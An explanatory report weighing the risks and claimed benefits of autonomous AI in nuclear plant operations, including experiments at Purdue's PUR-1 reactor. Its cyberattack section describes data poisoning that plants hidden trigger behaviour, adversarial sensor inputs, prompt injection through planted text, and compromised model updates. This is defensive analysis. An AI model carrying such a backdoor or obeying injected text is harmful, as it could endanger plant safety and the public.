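# The main risks of AI autonomy in nuclear operations: cyberattack, over-reliance, loss of accountability and unforeseen failures

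## What AI does in nuclear plants now and what autonomy would add

In this report, nuclear operations are the day-to-day running of civil nuclear power plants, research reactors, fuel factories and waste stores. The industry has been slow to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) because it is conservative and its regulators demand evidence of safety before they allow a change. By late 2026, the owners of most American reactors had adopted some form of AI, mainly for handling documents, and researchers had let a trained model adjust the power of a small university reactor. An autonomous AI would act on the plant without waiting for a person to approve each step. Supporters expect autonomy to make plants safer and more efficient, and to let one remote control centre run groups of small reactors. Critics fear cyberattack, over-reliance on AI, loss of accountability and unforeseen failures.

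### How operators run a reactor

In a reactor, uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, which then split more nuclei. Operators regulate this chain reaction largely with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods in lowers the power, and pulling them out raises it. Water or another coolant carries the heat away from the fuel, and in a power plant that heat makes steam for a turbine.

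Pressures, temperatures, water levels and flows have to stay within limits while this goes on. Automatic controllers hold most of them steady, and people in a central control room supervise the controllers, start and stop equipment, and step in when something goes wrong. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, uses "control loop" to mean all the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, including the human operators. By this definition, a program that moves a valve is in the control loop, but one that finds the valve's maintenance manual is not, however sophisticated the search.

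The people at the controls are licensed operators, each examined by a regulator. In the United States, only they, or trainees under their direction, may work the controls of a reactor. The organisation that runs the plant, called the licensee (or dutyholder in Britain), holds its own licence and is legally responsible for the facility, whichever supplier built the equipment.

The protection system is separate from the ordinary controls. It monitors a small set of measurements and, when one crosses a limit, automatically shuts the reactor down and starts cooling. Engineers make it dependable by traditional means, which Bye lists as diversity (different designs for the same job), analogue back-up and formal methods (mathematical proof that the logic does what its specification requires). The industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in this system, and Bye judges that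 it does not seem ready for AI.

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments of split nuclei release energy as they decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and about 15 megawatts a day later, which is still enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power supplies that their cooling depended on, and all three cores melted. An AI that only turned the reactor off when in doubt would therefore not have made the plant safe, because coolant must keep moving for days after shutdown.

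Designers use defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to a release of radioactive material. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and in most power reactors a containment building encloses the vessel. The protection system backs up the ordinary controls, and emergency cooling backs up normal cooling. Many newer designs add passive safety, which is cooling or shutdown that works by gravity, natural circulation or reactor physics, without electricity or an operator. The layers protect only to the extent that they are independent of one another, and much of the argument over AI is about whether it would leave them independent.

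### Controllers, trained models and language models

Automation in a reactor is nothing new. A standard example is a controller that keeps the water in a tank at a set level. It measures the error, which is the gap between the wanted level and the actual one, and moves a valve by the following rule:

valve movement = (A × present error) + (B × error accumulated so far) + (C × speed at which the error is changing)

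Engineers call this a PID controller, after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of the sum. Its behaviour depends on the three constants A, B and C, which a person has chosen. If the level swings up and down, an engineer can work out which constant is causing this. The long-standing safety questions about such a device are whether the constants are right and what happens if the sensor or the valve fails.

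A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. Developers show it many examples or, in reinforcement learning, let it try actions and score the results, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Bye recounts a case from the chemical industry, presented at an American regulatory conference in 2024, in which developers trained a model to hold the level of a tank because a PID controller could not. By that account, the trained model did the PID controller's job perfectly. However, nobody had written down a rule for it that an inspector could read.

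That absence of a written rule troubles safety analysts. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the consultancy Adelard points out that engineers have reason to use a trained model only where they cannot fully specify the right answer, because otherwise ordinary software would do the job. The tester of an AI component (the trained model inside the larger system) therefore often has no complete statement of correct behaviour to test against. Bye is less concerned, noting that a machine-learning model can, to a certain extent, be shown to give the same output for the same input, and so resembles conventional software in many ways. These positions are compatible because a model can give the same answer every time to one sensor reading and a very different answer to a slightly different reading. Adelard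 warns that noise on a steady signal could set off oscillations in this way. Repeatable test results therefore reveal little about how the model will handle untested inputs.

Models that keep learning in service pose a further problem because they change after they have passed their tests. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change would be safe, and mostly discusses models whose training ends before they enter service.

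Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also products of machine learning, but they generate text, and they can generate false statements as fluently as true ones. Developers may be pleased with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, as Bye puts it, while nuclear process control calls for failure rates of around one in a million. The figures are illustrative and do not measure quite the same thing, but the failure rates they imply differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The main concerns with a language model are whether a statement is true and whether the reader has the time and knowledge to notice if it is not. If a model writes a wrong pump number into a report, the error does not directly change anything in the plant, but it can cause harm if someone believes it.

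### Four levels of autonomy

How serious these weaknesses are depends on what the AI is allowed to do. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy, and the table gives nuclear examples of each.

| Level | What the AI may do | What people do | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Find or display information, with no recommendation | Interpret it and decide | An assistant that retrieves a maintenance procedure |
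| Advice | Suggest a diagnosis or an action | Review each suggestion and actively accept or refuse it | A tool that recommends replacing a pump bearing before it fails |
| Limited control | Take simple actions inside a preset limit | Watch, and veto if necessary | A model that adjusts the flow through one pipe, up to a fixed maximum |
| Full autonomy | Plan and carry out sequences of actions across several connected systems | Little oversight | A system that starts, runs and shuts down a remote reactor by itself |

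Risk rises unevenly across these levels. An AI that only supplies information can still mislead by leaving something out, which is harder to spot than an outright error, but an operator can check it against other sources. Advice is harder to check because the operator has to judge the reasons behind it, and a trained model may not give reasons that are both correct and understandable. Adelard's scheme classes predictive maintenance as advice, along with the use of AI to design systems and write their documentation.

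An AI with limited control acts instead of only giving advice. If it controls one valve, analysts can list what it might do wrong (open the valve too far, or not far enough), though they may not be able to say when. They cannot make such a list for a fully autonomous AI, because it combines many actions into plans and nobody can write down every possible plan in advance. A system supervising it can often react only after the plant has entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects that, without significant progress in assuring AI components, full autonomy will remain limited to settings where every possible behaviour is harmless, such as a robot working in an enclosed space. It advises the industry to develop and try out assurance methods for the levels up to limited control before tackling full autonomy.

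These categories are for discussion, and a real product can fall into more than one. A single AI agent might both answer questions about procedures and adjust a set-point.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

Most of the AI that plants use handles information. By October 2026, vendors had offered AI that year to nearly all of the 94 US reactors, and most had accepted, according to an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* excerpted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article attributes the fast adoption partly to technology companies, which want nuclear electricity for their data centres. The other reason it gives is that the plants, with ageing equipment and a skilled but shrinking workforce, produce enormous quantities of documents, on pavement cracks as well as reactor faults.

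The product with the widest reach is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. It is meant to help plant staff search large collections of documents, and is available to every commercial plant that belongs to the participating industry groups, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). One of its two assistants answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The other covers operating experience, the industry's record of past events. The assistants went through a six-month pilot before the August launch. Constellation Energy, whose 21 reactors generate about a third of American nuclear power, was an early adopter, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

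Atomic Canyon had started more modestly, with a search tool at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), a manager said that staff there spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, and that the tool was explicitly not a decision-maker. Trey Lauderdale, the chief executive, whose company sells AI to the nuclear industry, went further. He said in April 2025 that there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now", though the words "right now" leave room for him to change his mind.

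Other tools work on the defect reports that staff file, which someone must read, rank and pass to the right team. Nuclearn, an Arizona company founded by two industry veterans in 2021, sells software for this and other tasks, and has more than 65 American partners, according to *Spectrum*. Employees of Southern Nuclear, which runs plants in the south-eastern United States, have built AI agents for maintenance, operations, safety and performance reviews. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports thousands of documented uses of these agents across the company's plants. That count suggests the agents are popular, but it doesn't measure how often they make errors.

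AI is also now used in licensing. In a test by the US Department of Energy, a team used it to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that usually takes people four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The department announced the result itself and emphasised the speed, but the number of mistakes the reviewers found would be more useful. TerraPower, which is building its Natrium reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check designs and help with its permits, as its founder Bill Gates told visitors in October 2026. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, estimates that such tools do 70 to 90 per cent of a task, but says the expert has to examine the output and remains responsible for it.

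Condition monitoring, which uses sensor data to judge whether equipment is wearing out, has a longer history. Bye recalls that the Halden project was using early forms of machine learning to check signals and calibrate instruments in the 1990s. A more recent tool forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. Blue Wave AI Labs developed it with Constellation and Southern Nuclear, and the three companies won an innovation award from the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference*. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, engineers have combined a fault-diagnosis program with generative AI to give operators the diagnosis in readable language. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* presents this as research, not as a product in service.

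AI seems to have come closer to operating decisions than the *Spectrum* article suggests. The article says that all the language software from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon so far works under human supervision and that its models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". If that means that no language model moves equipment, nothing in the published accounts contradicts it. But in July Nuclearn (2026) announced Equipment AI, which combines live sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment faults and manage alarms in real time. The company claims that it is running at several plants and has significantly improved response time, but the announcement gives no figures for the improvement. The AI is giving advice inside the control loop if the control room acts on its diagnosis within minutes, but not if an engineer reads it at leisure.

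Bye anticipates this drift. A tool that searches old event reports raises no evident regulatory concern while engineers use it offline, but connecting it to the control room, or to a remote centre whose experts can alter the process, would change its status and subject it to the requirements for advisory systems in the control loop. AI could also affect operations more slowly, through latent failures, which are mistakes in maintenance or design that go unnoticed until the faulty part has to work. Human reliability analysts already wonder whether these failures will become more prominent, partly because of AI in design.

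AI remains experimental inside the control loop. The most visible experiments in the United States involve PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana that produces kilowatts of heat, compared with gigawatts at a power station. PUR-1 suits this work because, as of May 2025, it was the only American facility licensed for fully digital safety and control systems, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025). Purdue's engineers have built a digital twin of it, a computer model that runs alongside the reactor and predicts its behaviour. *Demonstrating Autonomous Control* (Chatzidakis, 2025), a presentation by the reactor's associate director, states that the goal is to validate semi-autonomous control. In July 2026, Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reported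 that a system in Idaho had adjusted the reactor's power over a cloud connection, first with an automatic control loop and then with a reinforcement-learning model added. PUR-1's own safety controls could still override the system. This counts as limited control on Adelard's scale because the instructions went to one auxiliary control rod.

Developers plan microreactors and other small reactors for remote places. Purdue University's own account of its work, *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, says that many of these reactors will be run from a single distant control centre for efficiency, and that PUR-1 serves as a test bed for the digital communication, AI tools and cybersecurity methods they would need. Remote operation does not require AI, since a licensed operator could run a distant reactor over a data link with no trained model involved. But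 if a few people are to watch many reactors, someone or something has to handle the routine adjustments at each, and autonomous systems could do that. In a more ambitious project, Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia are developing PROMETHEUS, which the trade magazine POWER describes as the first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

### Three questions and four risks

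Nuclear regulators already have a way to examine such proposals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Analysts answer them with probabilistic risk analysis, tracing the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimating how often each would occur. Bye insists that the questions and the required safety standard stay the same whatever the technology.

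The questions have fairly good answers for the model that holds the tank level. Engineers can restrict what it reads and what it can move, test it within those bounds, and rely on back-up safety systems to limit the consequences. The answers get worse as the AI's authority grows, because more can go wrong and there is less evidence about how likely each failure is. The decision then depends more on the consequences, which vary enormously with the plant. Bye can imagine full autonomy for a nuclear battery in a satellite, a plant deep underground in a remote place, or one on the moon. For normal industrial plants, Bye expects that some form of human oversight will probably still be required.

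People who worry about AI autonomy in ordinary plants cite four main risks. In a cyberattack, an intruder gains access to the AI component, its data or its communications, and uses the AI's authority to harm the plant or prevents the people supervising the AI from seeing what is happening. Over-reliance occurs when operators trust the automation more than its performance warrants, so they check too little, follow wrong advice or lose the skill to take over. Accountability is lost when the AI makes or shapes a decision and no one, whether the licensed operator, the licensee or the supplier, can properly explain it and answer for it. Unforeseen failures can occur without an attacker or a careless operator, when the AI meets conditions its training did not cover or pursues a badly specified goal, and does something no analyst anticipated.

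## The case that autonomy makes nuclear plants safer

Supporters of autonomy weigh these four risks against the risks of leaving people at the controls. Operators get tired, misread instruments and act on wrong beliefs, and those errors have helped destroy a reactor. Reactor developers, national laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) argue that machines could prevent many such errors. Some add that small reactors in remote places may never be affordable if each needs a full crew.

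### What supporters expect

In *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), the IAEA expects AI to detect abnormal situations early, reduce human error, and combine complex information to help people make decisions, or possibly make them itself. Plants would also spend less on maintenance and depend less on personnel. Chris Ritter, who runs the AI division at Idaho National Laboratory, goes further in the lab's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). He calls research on autonomous operation essential to making future plants safer, and says that with a good enough model of a reactor "you can eventually let AI safely assist in operating it".

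Much of the safety argument is that software can keep watch over more data than people can. At PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor, the remote station monitors 2,000 parameters and samples them a thousand times a second, according to slides by Chatzidakis (2026). No crew could follow that many. The IAEA gives the example of equipment inspections, which produce vast amounts of data, most of it with no sign of a flaw. People who do such repetitive work tend to make mistakes. A trained model can go through all the data and mark the places that an inspector should look at.

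These are mostly expectations, and the IAEA notes that most of the proposed applications are still pilots. It also warns that very complex models can behave in highly unexpected ways when given unreasonable or hostile input, but it leaves AI safety and security to a separate publication.

The staffing argument is easier to check because it is mainly arithmetic. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays, illness and training. A 1,000-megawatt plant spreads those wages over 200 times as much electricity as a 5-megawatt microreactor does. Microreactors would also be harder to staff because of where they might go. Developers have military bases and disaster areas in mind, and *GURU* (2026) describes AI software for a microreactor small enough for a helicopter to carry. Experienced staff are already scarce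 and would have to live wherever the reactor went. Purdue University therefore expects one distant control centre to run many reactors.

The savings from autonomy would depend on how many operators, guards and maintenance workers a regulator still required. The argument is also more about cost than safety. It matters for safety mainly where a plant would otherwise have a crew that is too small or poorly trained.

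### Three Mile Island

Supporters' best example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where automatic equipment started cooling the reactor and the operators turned most of the cooling off.

On 28 March the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Heat and pressure built up in the cooling system. As designed, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local citizens' group TMIA. A light in the control room showed only that the power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. Water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a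 third of what its cooling system could hold.

As the pressure fell, the high-pressure injection system started automatically and pumped emergency water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure with a cushion of steam. They had learned to hold this level steady and feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling with water until no cushion was left. A high level normally means that the reactor has plenty of water, but this time the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was emptying.

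The operators cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was without water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The *Report of the President's Commission* (1979) on the accident concluded that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

That finding is strong evidence that an automatic safety action can be better than people's decision to override it, but it is much weaker evidence for AI. A fixed rule written by an engineer started the injection pumps. Another fixed rule, to keep the pumps at full flow until pressure and temperature returned to a safe range, could have saved the core using 1970s electronics.

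It is hard to know what a trained model would have done in the operators' place, given the same misleading signal about the valve. A model that compared all the readings might have noticed that the pressure was dropping while the coolant stayed hot, which points to a leak. But a model trained to keep the pressuriser level steady would have throttled the pumps, as the operators did. Its training examples might well have included few small leaks like this one, because the regulator at the time, by the President's Commission's account, had given most of its attention to large pipe breaks.

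People also ended the leak by closing a backup valve. The commission's remedies focused on people too. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the commission recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence and that accredited institutions train operators and their supervisors. In *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, Pigford, one of the commissioners, agreed that a heavy emphasis on equipment had left too little emphasis on the adequacy of people, though he thought the commission's report overcorrected.

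### The share of events due to human error

One accident proves little about accidents in general, so proponents often cite the statistic that about 80 per cent of all events are due to human error. Riddle, in *Administrative Controls*, takes it from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), which drew heavily on training material from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's own safety body. The 80 per cent figure is a rule of thumb that covers many industries. For commercial nuclear power specifically, Riddle reports that analysts attributed three of every four significant events between 1995 and 1999 to human error.

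In the handbook, the department uses "event" for any undesirable change in equipment, or in people's health or behaviour, that is serious enough to exceed set criteria, whether or not it is an accident.

The 80 per cent has a further breakdown, which people quote less often. Individual workers' slips make up 30 per cent of the human errors, and the other 70 per cent are latent organisational weaknesses. GNEII's *Human Performance Improvement (HPI) Overview* (2016), a set of training slides with the same percentages, defines these as hidden deficiencies in an organisation's structures, processes or values, or flaws in equipment, that provoke errors or weaken the plant's defences. Out of 100 events, then:

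- 20 come from equipment failures
- 24 come from a mistake by the person doing the work (30 per cent of 80)
- 56 come from organisational weaknesses (70 per cent of 80)

An autonomous controller could plausibly remove some of the 24. It would do little about the 56, because the plant would still have managers, maintenance schedules and written procedures. The plant would also gain new staff who choose training data and approve software updates, and their mistakes, like a bad procedure, can stay hidden for years. The department describes human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in the system.

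Human error can also account for a high share of events even when errors are rare. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, cites regulatory data in which significant events fell from 2.38 per reactor per year in 1985 to 0.03 in 1999. Human error accounted for three quarters of these events in the last five years of that period. EPRI credits programmes that teach workers habits such as checking their own work and each other's. It calls the effect proven, which is too strong, since much else changed at the plants in those 15 years. Still, the industry became far safer by this measure without removing the operators.

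Significant events are so rare that supporters would struggle to show that autonomy had reduced them. At 0.03 events per reactor per year, a hundred reactors would have about three a year. If autonomy halved that number, it would take many years of operation to be confident that the improvement was real.

### Experiments with autonomous controllers

Supporters therefore need evidence from tests, and the most detailed numbers come from a simulator. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to change the power of a simulated pressurised water reactor. The model has 360 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. It receives the current and target power and outputs a position, a start time and a speed for each of two groups of control rods. The simulator carries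 out the command, and the run succeeds if the final power is within 5 per cent of the target.

After training on 100,000 simulated examples, the model succeeded in 97.4 per cent of 2,000 new runs, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on only 1,000. Lee and colleagues also tried a simple rule that moves the rods in proportion to the desired change in power, and it succeeded in 40.7 per cent of runs. A version of the rule with separate constants for small, medium and large increases and decreases reached 75.8 per cent.

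Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gap would probably be narrower against a modern controller. They call the simple rules PID controllers, but a PID controller keeps measuring and correcting, while these rules set the rods once and can't respond to what happens next. The language model can't respond either, because the simulator gives no readings until the run is over. Even so, the better rule succeeded every time in four of its six categories. It fell short mostly in large power reductions, where pushing the rods in further had little effect.

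The language model had trouble with small adjustments, succeeding in 86 per cent of cases. Almost all of its failures came when it moved both groups of rods at once, which it did in 75 runs and got right in 23. Lee and colleagues liken this to an experienced operator who saves a complex manoeuvre for when it is needed, but it looks more like an unsolved weakness because the manoeuvre failed about two-thirds of the time.

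In one passage they also put the model's worst error at under 2 per cent, which cannot be right, since 2.6 per cent of the runs missed by more than 5 per cent. No run missed by more than 10 per cent, the point at which they would expect a real reactor's protective systems to activate.

All of those runs began with the rods in the same position and all the equipment working. Lee and colleagues then trained another version on two starting positions. From the new position it succeeded in 90.3 per cent of runs, and its worst miss was 21.2 per cent. They did not test the model with faulty sensors, in abnormal conditions or on tasks with more than one step. They present it as a possible component of a larger safety system and as unfit to be used alone.

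Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, give the AI a narrower job. Their plant, also simulated, is a reactor cooled by molten salt. A reinforcement-learning model sets power targets and decides when to service the pumps, based partly on how worn they are. A separate algorithm, called a reference governor, checks each power target and keeps pump flow and temperature within limits. Ordinary PID controllers then move the rods and adjust the pumps. This should make a bad decision by the AI much less dangerous, if the limits are right. The tests covered a year of operation, short-term corrections from new measurements and a sudden change in conditions around the plant. But the reactor operates only between 50 and 100 per cent of full power, so the tests leave out start-up and shutdown.

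In the July 2026 experiment at PUR-1, a system in Idaho remotely adjusted the power of a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory reported that the team smoothed out small fluctuations in power and kept the reactor steady without anyone at Purdue moving a control rod by hand. The laboratory's announcement includes no error figures, no comparison between the trained model and the plain control loop, and no tests of accident conditions. The experiment shows that the connection works and that a trained model can make small adjustments to a live reactor. It is weak evidence about accidents at a power station, because PUR-1 produces too little heat after shutdown to endanger its fuel.

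Chatzidakis describes a more elaborate, semi-autonomous controller for the same reactor. One model identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power, and fixed rules then restrict which control actions are available. Another model forecasts the result of each remaining action. A scoring system rejects any action forecast to exceed a safety limit and ranks the rest, and the controller carries out the one with the highest score. The team has tested it on following changes in power demand and on false sensor readings. Chatzidakis warns that a shortage of abnormal data can limit how well such models perform. Reactors rarely malfunction, so there are few real examples to learn from, and simulations include only the faults that somebody thought of.

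Neither Lee and colleagues nor the Idaho laboratory reports how a licensed crew would have done on the same task. Crews already practise accidents on simulators, so the comparison is possible, and it would be the most direct test of the claim that a machine is safer than the people it replaces.

### The events that operators prevent

Operators also stop faults from becoming accidents, which is the main objection to counting only their errors. In March 2011, the tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also knocked out cooling at Fukushima Daini, a nearby plant. Workers there laid kilometres of temporary power cable by hand to restart the pumps, and no core melted. Software could not have laid the cable, and no procedure covered what the workers did.

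Most rescues are much smaller. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) covers industrial process plants in general, where recovery from a fault still relies heavily on operators, especially when the control software was not programmed to handle it. Operators read the alarms, procedures and trends, then work out how to bring the plant to a safe state without shutting it down. When they succeed, the disturbance often stays too small to be reported as an event.

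An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a plant has 1,000 disturbances and its crew handles 990 of them. The other ten become events, and investigators attribute eight of those to human error. The 80 per cent figure is then correct, but an autonomous system that replaced the crew would have to handle 99 per cent of disturbances just to do as well. Nobody knows the real numbers, because plants record events far more carefully than the disturbances their crews handle successfully.

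Supporters reasonably reply that few of them propose to remove people altogether. Even Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA and an enthusiast for the technology, told a symposium that "AI still needs a human to make sure it is right", NEI Magazine reported. Vyas and colleagues would let a language model propose a recovery plan for the rare faults that no programmer foresaw, but a separate validator, based on logical rules or a simulation, would check each step before any equipment moves. *GURU* proposes a similar arrangement for microreactors. Trained models rank the options, the choice between them is based on validated physics, and people supervise. At remote sites with nobody to lay a cable, developers count on passive safety to cool the fuel.

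Operators kept in reserve seldom act, so they lose the skill to take over. The validator can also be wrong, because it has to predict how the plant will respond when the plant is already behaving unexpectedly, and it can only start from what the instruments show. At Three Mile Island, a simulation that assumed the relief valve was shut, as the indicator light suggested, might well have approved the decision to throttle the pumps.

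## Cyberattack on automated control

An intruder could deliberately make a plant's instruments mislead its operators, as the indicator light at Three Mile Island did by accident. The same false readings could deceive an AI that relies on those instruments. People who rank cyberattack first among the dangers of autonomy argue that ordinary safety analysis underestimates it, because analysts calculate how often equipment fails by chance, whereas an attacker chooses what fails and when.

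### Why an attacker is worse than a random fault

Estimates of how rarely a controller and its back-up will fail together don't apply to an attacker who can disable both, and who can wait until other equipment is out of service for repair. If each fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together about once in a million demands, but only if the failures are independent. The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* lists physical damage and the disabling of safety or security systems among the possible results of a cyberattack, along with the theft of sensitive information or nuclear material.

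Autonomy makes a cyberattack more dangerous because an intruder who controls the AI gains whatever authority the plant has given it. If the AI only gave advice, the intruder would still have to deceive a person. If it moved the control rods itself, the intruder could move them without deceiving anyone.

AI that can find flaws in software has made the case more urgent. Steffenson, who manages research on cyber-enabled sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that for three decades defenders caught up each time attackers gained an advantage, but only because the gap stayed small enough to close. Steffenson doubts that it will stay that small. The organisations most exposed to sabotage, including energy companies, also have strong short-term reasons to connect everything, because connection is cheap and the value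 of resilience is hard to measure until they need it.

This reasoning is more convincing about the consequences of an attack than about its likelihood. Decades of operation have produced failure statistics for pumps and valves, but there are none comparable for sabotage, because the number of attacks depends on who wants to attack and what they are able to do. Attackers who break into a network must still learn how the particular reactor behaves, and a clumsy intervention would more likely trigger an automatic shutdown than an accident, though a shutdown would still cost the owner a lot of money.

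### How plants keep intruders out

Nuclear plants use one set of computers for administration, such as email and personnel records, and a separate set to run the reactor. As NDTV explains, this separation, often called an air gap, means the systems that control cooling and reactor operation have no connection to the internet.

Plants sort their digital equipment into security zones according to the harm that misuse could cause. The protection system belongs in the strictest zone, ordinary control equipment in a slightly less strict one, and office computers in the loosest. Stricter zones are allowed fewer connections, and staff must make more checks before changing anything in them.

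Some data still has to reach the office network, for example so that engineers can follow a pump's vibration from their desks. Plants send this data over one-way links. A typical link has a transmitter on the plant side, a receiver on the office side, and no hardware that could carry a signal back, so an intruder in the office network may be able to read the vibration data but cannot send a command through the link.

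Technicians also carry laptops, replacement parts and software updates across the boundary of an isolated system, and any of these can contain malicious code. For this reason, experts have warned over the years that isolation is not foolproof.

### How AI strains the separation

An AI that supplies information or advice can stay on the office side of a one-way link, because it only needs to read plant data. An AI with limited control has to send commands into the plant, so either someone opens a path back through the boundary, or the AI runs inside the control zone, where staff must carry in every new version of the model. The one-way link therefore offers much less protection once the AI can do physical harm.

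*An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) describes five layers of equipment in the experimental set-up at Purdue's reactor, PUR-1. Four of them, including the sensors and controllers, are inside the reactor facility. The fifth is in another building, where the researchers collect data and train their models. The commands in the July 2026 experiment came from much further away, in Idaho. A reactor this small is a sensible place to try remote commands, but a power station would need far stronger evidence before using them.

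AI also needs more data than people do. The *IoT Expert Report* (2026) from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament, finds that the nuclear industry is increasingly interested in combining advanced AI with networks of industrial sensors, in the hope of improving safety, security and efficiency. Licensees would have to inspect, update and defend each new sensor and connection. Few will train their own models, so they will also depend on AI companies and those companies' cloud providers and data contractors. Any of these suppliers can make mistakes or be compromised by an intruder without the licensee knowing.

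Small reactors run from a distant control centre are the hardest to protect, because operators need a communications link to run them, which rules out a complete air gap. NDTV notes that small modular reactors are also more automated than older plants, which could give attackers more targets. India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, has said the country will build them in populated areas and at large factories, where an accident would affect more people than at a remote site.

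Designers can limit what a broken or hijacked link could do. They can build the reactor to reject any command outside a narrow range, and to shut down and cool itself when contact is lost. An attack on the link would then cut off the electricity without endangering the fuel. Losing electricity could still be dangerous for a hospital or a military base with no other supply, so a safe shutdown doesn't remove an attacker's motive.

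### Three routes through the AI itself

An AI component still needs ordinary computer security, such as passwords and updates, because it runs on computers. The IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies*, a research project description, identifies further weaknesses that come with AI: someone may manipulate data while the model is being developed or used, and the model's workings are hard to inspect. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses through the training data, the inputs, or the model and its supplier.

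An attacker can compromise a model before it reaches the plant by altering its training data, often called data poisoning. The model then performs well in general but badly in conditions the attacker has chosen. Testers may see nothing wrong unless they happen to try those conditions. Inspectors also cannot search the model for a suspicious instruction, as they can with conventional software.

Falsified training data is less of a risk when a model is trained only on a plant's own recordings, because the licensee controls that source, unlike the internet text used to train chatbots. The risk is greater in another way, because real malfunctions are so scarce that a model may learn what a small leak looks like from a handful of simulated examples. If someone falsified a few of those, there would be little genuine data to compare them with.

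An attacker can falsify the inputs to a model that is already in service. A false sensor signal could mislead the model, just as it would mislead an operator or a PID controller. Adelard warns that trained models are sensitive to small changes in their inputs, and an attacker could exploit this by altering a signal so slightly that a person would dismiss the difference as noise. Language models can also mistake text planted in a document for an instruction from their user.

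A reactor's power, coolant flow and temperature rise across the core are physically linked, which gives some protection against falsified readings. If an attacker changes one reading, comparing it with another instrument can reveal the mismatch, so the attacker has to change several readings consistently to avoid detection. The protection is weaker if the model receives only a few signals or if nobody compares them.

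The remaining route is a compromised model or supplier. An attacker might tamper with a model before delivery or with a later update. An attack designed for one plant's custom equipment is of little use against another plant, but if one company supplies the same controller to fifty small reactors, one bad update could reach all fifty. The supply of document tools to American plants is already concentrated, though a compromised document assistant would at worst leak information or give staff false answers.

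### What attackers have reached so far

No publicly known cyberattack has caused a nuclear plant to release radioactive material, but attackers have got into nuclear facilities many times. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has documented 16 cyberattacks, according to *Nuclear power plants have been hacked*, a review in the Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed. The table lists the best-known cases.

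| Date | Facility | What the attack reached | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Davis-Besse power plant, United States | Plant network and monitoring computers | Operators lost displays for several hours |
| 2009–2010 | Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Control equipment | Serious damage to the enrichment programme |
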